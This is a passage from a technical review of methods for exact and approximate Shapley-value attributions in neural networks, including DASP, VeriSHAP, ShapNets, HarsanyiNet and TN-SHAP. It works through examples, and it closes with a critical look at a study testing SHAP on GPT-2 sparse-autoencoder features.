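Gast and Roth printed $\mu+v$ instead of $\mu^2+v$, which would give a negative variance for $\mu=2$ and $v=1$. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018) has the correct version. For max pooling, the method repeatedly applies a formula for the mean and variance of the larger of two independent Gaussian values until it has covered the whole patch.

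DASP subtracts the mean output without feature $i$ from the mean output with it. It repeats this for each coalition size and averages the differences.

A single unit with three features shows how well this works:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3),\qquad x=(1,1,1),\quad b=(0,0,0).$$

| Other features present | Exact average output without $x_1$ | Exact average output with $x_1$ | Exact difference | DASP difference |
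|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **0.83** | **0.89** |

The weighted sum is random only in the middle row, where one other feature is present and the sum is either 1 or −1. DASP replaces these two values with a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1, which gives an average ReLU output of 0.40. Adding $x_1$ raises the mean to 1 and the average output to 1.08.

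Feature $x_2$ gets the same 0.89, and $x_3$ gets its exact value of −0.67. Rescale and integrated gradients both give $(1,1,-1)$, so DASP is much closer, even though a Gaussian is a poor model of a sum that takes only two values.

DASP's attributions add up to 1.12 here, although the output rises by 1. The method does not guarantee completeness, because it approximates each average separately. Unlike with DeepSHAP, the size of the gap therefore gives some indication of the error. The standard correction mentioned earlier, which divides the gap equally among the features, would reduce the squared error in this example by two thirds.

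### Where DASP's bias comes from

The variance rule for an affine layer is correct only if the incoming units vary independently. In a real network they don't, because units in the same layer share inputs. Chen and colleagues identify this as the source of DASP's bias and note that the method has no sampling noise.

The problem starts at the second nonlinear layer. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the average output depends only on the average of each hidden unit, not on how the units vary together, so the only error comes from the Gaussian assumption. In a deeper network, calculating the average output of the next ReLU also requires the variance of its weighted sum, which depends on how the incoming units vary together.

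An extreme case is a network that contains the unit above twice and subtracts one copy from the other:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2),\qquad h_1=h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3).$$

The output is always 0, so every feature's Shapley value is 0. DASP treats the two copies as independent and adds their variances. With one other feature present, it calculates an average output of 0.33 without $x_1$ and 0.49 with it. After averaging over the three coalition sizes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get an attribution of 0.05. Like DeepLIFT, DASP can also give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

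Tracking the covariance of every pair of units would remove this error. But a layer of 4,096 units has over 8 million pairs, and the ReLU step would still discard the shape of the distribution.

### DASP's cost and limits

DASP evaluates the network for each combination of $n$ features and $n$ coalition sizes, so it needs on the order of $n^2$ evaluations. Each combination takes one pass with the feature and one without, and a pass that carries variances takes about twice the computation of an ordinary one. For the 18-feature Parkinson's network, this comes to roughly 1,300 ordinary evaluations, compared with 262,144 for the exact values. A 784-pixel image would need about 2.5 million.

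Ancona and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations to the order of $Kn$ by using only $K$ evenly spaced coalition sizes. With ten sizes, the 784-pixel image needs about 31,000 ordinary evaluations, which is much less computation than a long sampling run but far more than DeepLIFT's single backward pass.

The original method supports only a zero baseline. Replacing $w_{\ell j}x_\ell$ with $w_{\ell j}(x_\ell-b_\ell)$ and starting from the baseline's weighted sum would extend it to any other baseline. Averaging the results over a background set would then estimate marginal Shapley values, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the full computation would have to be repeated for every baseline.

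Each type of layer also needs its own rule for means and variances. The 2019 paper covers affine layers, ReLUs and pooling, which is enough for its three test networks but not for a transformer. Ancona's Keras code for Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) depends on a separate package that supplies these layers. DASP is most attractive for a moderately sized network built from supported layers, when the analyst has one baseline in mind and sampling is too slow.

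### VeriSHAP: bounding many coalitions at once

VeriSHAP comes from neural network verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in some region. A typical goal is to prove that no small change to an image can alter its predicted class. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) used repeated bounding to estimate how likely a network is to produce certain outputs. Three of the five researchers behind VeriSHAP had worked on that method.

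The basic tool is bound propagation. If every input lies in a known interval, we can compute an interval for each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. For a ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval.

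To use this for Shapley values, VeriSHAP gives each feature a switch $m_j$, which is 0 if the feature is absent and 1 if it is present:

$$\text{input}_j=b_j+m_j(x_j-b_j).$$

Fixing some switches and leaving the rest free defines a set of coalitions. Bound propagation then gives a lower and an upper limit on how much feature $i$ adds to any coalition in the set. It lets the free switches take every value between 0 and 1, which includes inputs that are not part of the Shapley game, but this can only widen the limits. In a check on three small datasets, *Verified SHAP* found that nearly all the looseness in the limits came from the bound propagation itself rather than from these extra inputs.

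Suppose a set $\mathcal B$ fixes $r$ features as present and $q$ as absent. Its total weight in Shapley's formula is

$$\Lambda_{\mathcal B}=\frac{r!\,q!}{(r+q+1)!},$$

which is the probability that, in a random order, feature $i$ arrives after all $r$ present features and before all $q$ absent ones. If the sets together cover every coalition exactly once, then

$$\sum_{\mathcal B}\Lambda_{\mathcal B}\,\underline\Delta_{\mathcal B}\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_{\mathcal B}\Lambda_{\mathcal B}\,\overline\Delta_{\mathcal B},$$

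where $\underline\Delta_{\mathcal B}$ and $\overline\Delta_{\mathcal B}$ are the limits on what $i$ adds within each set. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits a set in two by fixing one more feature and calculates new limits for each half.

### One split, worked through

Take a unit in which the third feature matters most:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+3x_3-3),\qquad x=(1,1,1),\quad b=(0,0,0).$$

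To find the Shapley value of $x_1$, VeriSHAP starts with all four coalitions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ in one set, then splits that set on $x_3$.

| Set of coalitions | Weight | Output without $x_1$ | Output with $x_1$ | Limits on what $x_1$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| $x_3$ absent | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ present | ½ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Before the split, the Shapley value could be anywhere from −1 to 2. Afterwards, it lies between $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot0=0$ and $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot2=1$.

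These limits are still too wide because the interval rules treat the outputs with and without $x_1$ as unrelated. When $x_3$ is present, the unit is always on. Its output is $m_2$ without $x_1$ and $1+m_2$ with it, so $x_1$ adds exactly 1. VeriSHAP captures this because it propagates bounds that are linear functions of the switches, instead of just numbers. After only one split, and without evaluating each coalition separately, both bounds equal $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac12$, which is the exact Shapley value.

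The choice of feature to split on matters. Splitting on $x_2$ first would leave the interval bounds at −½ and 1½, because the unit could still be on or off in both halves. VeriSHAP splits on the free switch that it estimates could affect the result most. It works first on the sets of coalitions whose bounds contribute most to the remaining gap, and stops splitting a set once its bounds meet. A full run bounds the Shapley values of all the features together, because bounds on the network's output over a set of coalitions can be used for every feature. With a background set, VeriSHAP bounds the output for each row and averages the bounds.

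### Exact values for 64 superpixels

*Verified SHAP* tested the algorithm on an image of a handwritten 2 to find which parts of it affected the network's score for the digit 4. The network had two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 392 and 64 units. The features were an 8 by 8 grid of superpixels (small blocks of pixels switched on or off together), and the baseline was zero.

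The grid has 64 players, so there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ coalitions. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds on one graphics processor. It took 512 rounds and split up to 4,096 sets in each, or at most about 2 million in total. The broad pattern of the attributions was visible after 25 seconds.

This was possible because the output stayed constant over many large sets of coalitions. The zero baseline probably helped, because superpixels in the black border already match it, which leaves fewer than 64 active players. The 34-second run is still remarkable, but it covered only one image, and other images, networks or baselines may be harder. For two sets of colour photographs, the researchers allowed up to two hours per run.

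### Tabular results and failures

The tabular experiments are more demanding in one respect, because they use marginal Shapley values with a background set of 100 rows. The table gives the median time over ten inputs for each network. "Within 10%" means every Shapley value is known to within ±10% of the output being explained. A dash means VeriSHAP reached the ten-minute limit or ran out of memory before achieving the required precision.

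| Dataset | Features | Units in each hidden layer | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | 8, 8 | 37 s | 322 s | – |
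| Hepatitis C | 28 | 8, 8 | – | – | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | 269 s | – | – |
| Lung cancer | 56 | 4, 4 | – | – | – |
| Online news | 58 | 64, 64 | – | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | – | – |

The largest exact result is for the automobile data, which has $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) coalitions. The SHAP library's exact explainer, which enumerates every coalition, was faster on the first two datasets, taking 4 and 9 seconds, but ran out of memory on all the larger ones.

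The sonar result covers $2^{60}$ coalitions, but its bounds can be too wide to show even the sign of a typical attribution. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get 1.7 percent of it, while the uncertainty is plus or minus 10 percent. A separate run on one sonar input reduced the uncertainty to 1.13 percent in 400 seconds, which is enough to identify the most important features but not to rank the rest.

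### Why some small networks take longer than large ones

Network size doesn't explain the three failures. The lung cancer network has only eight hidden units, while VeriSHAP handled the 192-unit credit default network in just over two minutes. The number of features doesn't explain them either, since the sonar data has the most.

The algorithm's running time depends on how nonlinear the network is over the inputs in the game. For a linear model, the first set of bounds is exact. If a few splits reach regions where no ReLU switches on or off, the algorithm finishes quickly. If the units keep switching, it has to keep splitting until many sets contain a single coalition, and in the worst case this is no better than enumeration.

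An experiment with networks of different sizes supports this explanation. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 units on the mushroom data. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, because each round of bounds took longer. The number of rounds jumped between one and two hidden units but hardly changed after that, probably because the larger networks had all learned similar functions.

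The type of nonlinearity had a bigger effect. With eight hidden units on the same data, exact values took 25 seconds for ReLU, 70 seconds for Swish and 670 seconds for tanh. Swish and tanh are smooth curves, so splitting makes the network nearly linear but never completely so. Bounds within 1 percent took only 35 seconds for Swish and 37 seconds for tanh, and they are enough for an analyst who can accept a small uncertainty.

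The three networks that failed also had the lowest test accuracies of the tabular classifiers. The one for hepatitis C was right 25 percent of the time with four classes, which is no better than guessing. Networks that fit noise may learn more irregular functions, but three cases are too few to confirm this. A user can recognise a difficult network early, because the width of the first bounds had a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic scales, with the number of sets VeriSHAP needed to get within 10 percent across the tabular networks.

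### What the exact values have tested so far

VeriSHAP's exact values can also be used to measure the error of faster estimators. The researchers compared it with Kernel SHAP and TreeMSR, which fits decision trees to the network's outputs and uses sampling to correct their errors. On the mushroom, credit default and automobile data, neither estimator could match VeriSHAP's accuracy before running out of memory. A single Kernel SHAP estimate was much faster, though. On the mushroom data, at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, it took about 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values. Running it 100 times took 346 seconds, but the repetitions are useful because a single estimate doesn't show how noisy it is.

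A second benchmark used the mean of each dataset as the baseline and measured mean squared error over 100 runs. LeverageSHAP, which chooses coalitions for the regression more efficiently, was more accurate than Kernel SHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets, a weakness that was not obvious in earlier tests on tree models. LinearMSR performed about as well as LeverageSHAP.

All of these are sampling or regression methods. The benchmark doesn't include DeepSHAP or any gradient method, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy an analyst would gain by switching from one of those to VeriSHAP. That comparison should be easy to run, because DeepSHAP supports the weighted sums and ReLUs that make up the tabular networks, and VeriSHAP has already produced exact values for networks with up to 25 features.

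## Can a network be designed so that its Shapley values are cheap?

VeriSHAP works on a network that is already trained, and its running time depends on what the network learned. Before training, one can instead choose an architecture that makes Shapley values easy to compute. *Verified SHAP* notes that earlier exact methods relied on such architectural restrictions.

The strictest design is a generalised additive model, which allows no interactions between features. It is a sum of one-variable functions, each of which can be a small neural network. Each feature's baseline Shapley value is therefore the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. The designs below allow some interactions but are meant to keep the calculation manageable.

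### ShapNets: sums of small functions

A shallow ShapNet, the simpler of the two designs by Wang and colleagues, adds up the outputs of many modules, each a function of only two to four features. A module with $k$ features evaluates its function on all $2^k$ coalitions of those features and calculates their Shapley values directly. Features outside the module get a value of zero from it. Shapley values add across a sum of games, so summing each feature's values over the modules gives its exact Shapley value for the whole network.

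For example, take $x_1x_2+x_2x_3^2$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The first module gives ½ each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second gives ½ each to $x_2$ and $x_3$, for a total of $(\tfrac12,1,\tfrac12)$. A chain of 30 features linked this way needs 29 modules and 116 evaluations of small functions, compared with over a billion evaluations of the full model. The analyst can also change the baseline after training, because the modules' functions stay the same.

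However, no module can detect a pattern involving more than four features. A 32 by 32 image has about 45 billion sets of four pixels, so a practical network covers very few of them. Chen, Lou and colleagues' shallow ShapNets got 40 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 20 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent.

Deep ShapNets get around this by stacking modules in stages. Each feature has its own slot, and a module replaces the values in its features' slots with their Shapley values, which become the inputs to the next stage. Each stage pairs up different features, so 16 features need four stages of eight modules before every feature can interact with every other.

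Stacking modules makes the attributions inexact. Suppose three features all equal 1 and have zero baselines. A first-stage module multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ and puts ½ in each of their slots. A second-stage module multiplies the slots of features 1 and 3 and splits the result, ½, into ¼ each. If the module that handles feature 2's slot outputs zero, the final attributions are $(\tfrac14,0,\tfrac14)$. But the network computes $x_1x_2x_3/2$, so the exact values are ⅙ each. The error arises because feature 1's slot also depends on feature 2, but the second stage credits that slot's entire contribution to feature 1. Deep ShapNets still satisfy completeness and give zero to any feature at its baseline value.

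On the Yeast data, the built-in attributions of Deep ShapNets had over three times the average error of Kernel SHAP with 77 samples, but on the breast cancer data they had less than half its error.

Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of their designs with that of ordinary networks that had about the same number of parameters. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Data | Inputs | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet | Ordinary network | Additive model |
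|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 8 | 57.7 | 58.5 | 57.5 | 59.7 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 pixels | – | 99.5 | 99.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | – | 82.1 | 80.0 | – |

The restriction seems to reduce performance only slightly here, but the last column weakens the tabular evidence. The additive model has no interactions, yet it did best on Yeast and nearly best on breast cancer. These datasets therefore can't show whether a ShapNet captures the interactions that a harder problem would need. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was deliberately simple, and the best classifiers of the time reached 99.7 percent accuracy.

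A Deep ShapNet needs about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, because each two-feature module evaluates four coalitions. The same pass produces both the prediction and its explanation. Even so, with 16 features, one pass took about 1.5 times as long as explaining the ordinary network with 77 samples of Kernel SHAP.

Built-in attributions are more useful during training. Expected gradients and similar methods have to differentiate a gradient to penalise attributions, but in a ShapNet the attributions are ordinary activations. When Wang and colleagues penalised large attributions on the breast cancer data, their measure of sparsity rose from 0.21 to 0.84 while accuracy stayed at 96 percent.

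### HarsanyiNet: units that need all their inputs

HarsanyiNet allows interactions of any size but restricts their form. It relies on the fact that the Shapley value divides each Harsanyi dividend $H(S)$, the joint effect described earlier, equally among the features in $S$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{H(S)}{|S|}.$$

For an ordinary network, this formula takes no less computation than Shapley's, since there are $2^n$ dividends to calculate. HarsanyiNet makes the formula quick to compute by giving each hidden unit exactly one nonzero dividend.

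Suppose a unit adds 0.6 to the output if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and nothing otherwise. Its only dividend is $H(\{1,2,3\})=0.6$, so each feature gets 0.2. If a second unit subtracts 0.2 when features 1 and 2 are both present, those two features lose 0.1 each. The attributions are then $(0.1,0.1,0.2)$, which sum to the total change in output of 0.4.

Four steps in the architecture enforce this all-or-nothing behaviour.

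1. Each unit takes a weighted sum of selected units in the layer below, called its children. In the first layer, the children are the features' changes from baseline, $x_i-b_i$.
2. A gate multiplies the sum by 1 if every child is nonzero, and by 0 otherwise.
3. A ReLU removes negative values.
4. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in all layers, through direct connections.

A unit's receptive field $R_u$ is the set of features that reach it through its children. Removing any of these features puts a zero in the first layer, which closes the gate of every unit that uses it, then the gates of the units above those. Writing $z_u$ for the unit's value and $w_u$ for its weight in the output,

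$$\phi_i=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|}.$$

The network learns which children each unit uses. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 is hard to train, so Chen, Lou and colleagues use a smooth one based on tanh. The smooth gate still equals zero whenever a child is zero, so the Shapley values remain exact. The measured errors were around $10^{-7}$ or less, which is rounding error.

The baseline is part of the architecture, and Chen, Lou and colleagues set it to zero for every feature. If the baseline is changed after training so that an absent feature takes a nonzero value, the gates stay open, and dividing each unit's contribution equally no longer gives the Shapley values. Unlike a shallow ShapNet, HarsanyiNet therefore can't provide exact marginal values for an arbitrary background set. This is a serious limitation when no single baseline is easy to defend.

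The gates also affect the predictions. For example, a unit may output $x_1+x_2$ when its gate is open. If $x_1=3$, the output approaches 3 as $x_2$ falls towards 0, but at exactly 0 the gate closes and the output drops to 0. The smooth gate turns this jump into a steep slope. This sharp change could be awkward for a feature such as the number of missed payments, where zero is common and meaningful.

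### What HarsanyiNet costs

On three tabular datasets with 8 to 12 features, HarsanyiNet's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of a Deep ShapNet's. On images, HarsanyiNet was much more accurate, scoring 99.2 percent on digits and 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9 and 73.5 percent for Deep ShapNets. But Wang and colleagues had reported 99.5 and 82.1 percent for their Deep ShapNets, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in training or network size.

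Chen, Lou and colleagues also compared HarsanyiNet with published results from ordinary networks on two harder image datasets. It classified 95.5 percent of flower photographs correctly, compared with 97.9 percent for a ResNet-50, and 96.8 percent of chest X-rays, compared with 96.3 percent for a specialised network. In both cases, its input was the features of VGG-16, a pretrained image network. The Shapley values are exact, but they divide the prediction among 196 locations in VGG-16's feature map rather than among pixels. Each location summarises a large region of the image, and these regions overlap. The smaller image models begin with an ordinary convolution and pooling layer, so their Shapley values are not for individual pixels either.

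Each training epoch took 205 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 107 for an ordinary network of similar size, and 5.0 seconds on census data, compared with 1.9. Explaining a prediction takes one forward pass and negligible extra arithmetic.

The number of units limits how many interactions the network can contain. The tabular version has 300 units, while 12 features have 4,095 possible interactions. Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this is enough because ordinary networks also rely on only a few strong interactions, and they found this pattern in several trained networks. For images, they measured interactions among only eight regions, so the evidence for full-sized images is weaker.

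### TN-SHAP: a tractable copy of an existing model

An analyst who can't replace a model can approximate it with one that is easier to explain. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) introduced TN-SHAP, which fits a multilinear surrogate to the model's behaviour around the explained input. For a multilinear function, Owen's integral along the diagonal gives the Shapley value without a separate extension of the game.

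One example is the function $3x_1+x_1x_2-2x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline. When the other features are a fraction $t$ of the way to their final values, switching $x_1$ on adds $3+t-2t^2$. Averaging this over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $3+\tfrac12-\tfrac23=2\tfrac56$, the Shapley value of $x_1$. With $n$ features, the added amount is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ points determine it. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a version for graph-structured surrogates, proves that this calculation is exact.

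TN-SHAP uses an equivalent calculation that finds the total contribution at each coalition size. It evaluates the surrogate $2n$ times per feature, or 5,000 times in total for 50 features. (The pseudocode that Heidari and colleagues printed omits a scaling step from their derivation. For the model $x_1$ with a second, unused feature, it would give $x_1$ a Shapley value of ½ instead of 1.)

A multilinear function of $n$ features has $2^n$ coefficients, too many to store when $n$ is 50. A tensor network represents them as products of small arrays arranged in a chain or a tree. The size of the arrays, called the rank, determines how complicated the interactions can be. A small neural network can first transform each feature separately to capture curved effects.

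The Shapley values are exact for the surrogate, which may differ from the original model. If the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's for every coalition, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the original model's. This guarantee is hard to use because checking $\varepsilon$ requires the model's output for all $2^n$ coalitions. Heidari and colleagues instead monitor how well the surrogate fits data near the explained input, but coalitions with many absent features can be far from that input.

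They tested TN-SHAP on ordinary networks trained on small tabular datasets with up to 10 features. Fitting a surrogate took about 250 evaluations of the original network. On diabetes data, the attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the exact values, where 1 means the two sets are proportional. KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP, reached 0.990 with 100 samples.

| Method | Time per explained input |
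|---|---|
| TN-SHAP, after fitting | 2.8 ms |
| TN-SHAP, with a share of the fitting time | 68 ms |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 samples | 88 ms |

TN-SHAP is about 30 times faster once the surrogate exists, but only 1.3 times faster when each input's share of the fitting time is included. One fit serves a group of inputs, so explaining a single input would take several seconds. In the accuracy comparison, KernelSHAP-IQ's squared error oddly nearly doubled when it used 1,000 samples, although 10 features have only 1,024 coalitions. Sampling noise should nearly vanish with that many samples, so the two methods may have been estimating slightly different quantities.

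Heidari and colleagues also tested synthetic functions with 50 and 100 features, only a tenth of which mattered. With 100 features and 1,000 evaluations of the original function, TN-SHAP recovered 76 to 98 percent of the important features, depending on the function. This result is promising for screening features, but it doesn't measure the error in the Shapley values.

### Narrow networks and polynomial networks

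A tensor network can also be the model itself. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, proved that exact marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the model is a tensor train (a chain-shaped tensor network) and the features are discrete. The background distribution can be a tensor train too, which allows complicated dependence among the absent features. The computation remains intractable for tensor networks of unrestricted shape.

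They used this result to study binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing Shapley values for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer. Limiting the width makes it tractable, because a network of fixed width converts into a tensor train in polynomial time, even if it is very deep. The conversion time contains the factor $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of inputs that must agree before a unit switches on. With $R=10$, this factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and $10^{20}$ for a width of 20, so a useful network may be too wide to benefit.

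Polynomial networks instead make it possible to compute the Aumann–Shapley value exactly. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the ReLU in a graph network with $z+\theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned weight. Each of the network's $L$ blocks can double the degree of the polynomial, so the output has degree at most $2^L$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses its evaluation points so that it integrates polynomials exactly, then needs only $2^{L-1}$ gradients. Their four-block network needs eight gradients, and any baseline can be used.

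This gives exact integrated gradients, which generally differ from ordinary Shapley values. The two agree in a network with one block because its output is quadratic, and a single gradient at the midpoint gives both.

Feng, Yang and colleagues compared the polynomial network with an ordinary graph network of nearly the same size on a synthetic graph, three sets of molecules and a set of sentences.

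| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, polynomial | Epochs, ordinary | Epochs, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 97.29 | 96.43 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90 | 89.85 | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62 | 84.34 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78 | 80.98 | 100 | 800 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 90.95 | 90.23 | 20 | 20 |

Any drop in accuracy was under one percentage point, but training took up to eight times as many epochs. The graphs were small, mostly averaging 10 to 34 nodes. Depth is the main constraint, since ten blocks would need 512 gradients and repeated squaring can make the activations very large. The method also explains only the score before the softmax, because the softmax isn't a polynomial.

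Feng, Yang and colleagues also mention a result by Hesse and colleagues for networks without bias terms. In such a ReLU network, the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input, so one backward pass gives exact integrated gradients. This takes even less computation, but it works only with a zero baseline.

### When a restricted design is worth using

These designs make the most sense when nobody has built the model yet and a restricted one predicts as well as an unrestricted one. The analyst then gets exact Shapley values for every prediction, with no approximation error to worry about. An additive model is a sensible first try because it did well in the ShapNet comparison. If it isn't accurate enough, a shallow ShapNet adds interactions among small groups of features and still lets the analyst choose the baseline.

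The tabular experiments make the benefit look larger than it is. An ordinary network with 8 features needs only 256 evaluations for exact baseline Shapley values, and one with 12 features needs 4,096. These evaluations take little time on a small network, so a special architecture is useful mainly for explaining millions of predictions or for including the attributions in the training objective. Such architectures could save much more computation on images, but there the shallow ShapNet loses most of its accuracy, the Deep ShapNet's values are no longer exact, and HarsanyiNet gives attributions for feature-map locations instead of pixels.

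None of the restricted architectures can explain a network already in use. A replacement trained on the same data can have different attributions, even if it is equally accurate. Suppose one feature is an exact copy of another, as in the first section's example. A model that uses only $x_1$ and a model that uses only $x_2$ make identical predictions on all the data, but the first has marginal Shapley values of $(\tfrac12,0)$ and the second has $(0,\tfrac12)$. A bank that has rejected an applicant with the first model can't explain its decision with the second. It needs a method that evaluates the original network, such as sampling or VeriSHAP, or a surrogate checked against that network's outputs for many coalitions.

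## Do the estimates identify what drives a model's output?

Someone who wants to change or audit a model needs to know which inputs drive its output. Researchers have tested whether attributions identify those inputs by intervening on a model, by generating data with known effects, and by marking the relevant part of an image. These tests don't measure how well a method approximates Shapley values, because exact values can fail and poor estimates can pass. A low score has three possible causes: the attributions are inaccurate estimates of the Shapley values, the baseline doesn't suit the question, or the test measures something that Shapley values don't describe. Researchers can check for the first cause by scoring exact or sampled Shapley values on the same test. If those do just as badly, estimation error doesn't explain the low score.

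### Features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions by intervening on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The sparse autoencoder they used is a network that rewrites the activations of the model's layer 7 as a combination of a few directions from a set of 32,768. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one matches a recognisable concept.

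Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict from the features at a sentence's last token whether a film review was positive. A linear probe on all 32,768 features was 76.1 percent accurate. The other probe, a network with 32 hidden ReLU units, used only the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 percent of sentences. It was 73.5 percent accurate.

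For the linear probe, SHAP's LinearExplainer calculated exact marginal Shapley values with a background of 100 sentences. For the small network, DeepExplainer estimated them for the score before the sigmoid, with the additivity check on. The competing scores were integrated gradients, the gradient times the change from baseline, and the size of the probe's weights, keeping their sign for the linear probe.

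In the main intervention, steering, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one feature at the last token, converted the edited features back into activations and let the language model continue. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation, across the 116 features, between each score averaged over 2,000 sentences and the effect of steering. Bold figures remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

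| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exact Shapley values (both gradient methods are identical) | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Small network | DeepExplainer | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient times change from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Small network | Size of weights | −0.01 | – |

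Integrated gradients matched DeepExplainer on the size of effects with about half as many backward passes, because it used 50 steps and DeepExplainer used 100 baselines. The linear probe's weights, which require no explainer, predicted direction much better than exact Shapley values did.

Estimation error can't explain that second result, because the Shapley values for the linear probe are exact. The averaging can. For a linear probe, the average attribution of feature $j$ is

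$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean over the explained sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean over the background. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the expected difference is zero. If a feature's activation has a standard deviation of 1, the two means will typically differ by about 0.1, in either direction. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is therefore the sign of the weight times what is close to a coin flip.

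The same problem affects the small network. Swapping the explained input and the baseline reverses the sign of every baseline Shapley value and every Rescale attribution. When both come from the same population, positive and negative attributions therefore cancel on average for any model. This makes the direction column weak evidence of whether SHAP gets the direction right for a particular sentence. Steering also measures the effect of increasing a feature, which the weight gives exactly for a linear function.

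The results on size are tentative. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token instead of only the last, the small network's two significant results were no longer significant. They also repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 results was significant after correction. Part of the correlation may come from scale, because they steered features with larger typical activations more strongly, and such features also tend to get larger attributions.

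A test on individual sentences avoids the cancellation. For 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with that sentence's own attributions. The correlation, taking direction into account, was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network. For the averaged attributions, the correlations on the same features were −0.31 and −0.44, so most of the sentence-level attributions' advantage comes from the averages being negatively correlated with the effects.

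Exact Shapley values therefore predicted direction only weakly, even on single sentences. The baseline could be part of the reason. Suppose a feature has weight 1, a background mean of 0.5 and an activation of 0.2. Its Shapley value is −0.3, but setting it to zero lowers the probe's score by 0.2. But such reversals should be uncommon, because the features are usually zero and an active feature is normally above its mean.

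The mismatch more likely arises because the attributions explain the probe, while the test measures effects on the language model, which may not use the features as the probe does. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately tested the language model because it is what researchers want to understand. Measuring how the same interventions change the probe's output would show how much of the mismatch comes from that choice.

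The study can't separate the causes for the small network because it includes no exact or sampled Shapley values for that network. Sampling them would be easy because the network has only 32 hidden units, and one explanation with 116 features, 100 background rows and 200 random orders needs about 2.3 million evaluations.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known way. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful." They then checked how often an attribution method ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't. For the linear probe, sentence-level Shapley values scored 79 percent on insertions but only 52 percent on deletions, where guessing would score 50 percent on either. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may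 also matter. They recorded activations at the last token, which is right beside an added clause but can be far from a deleted word.

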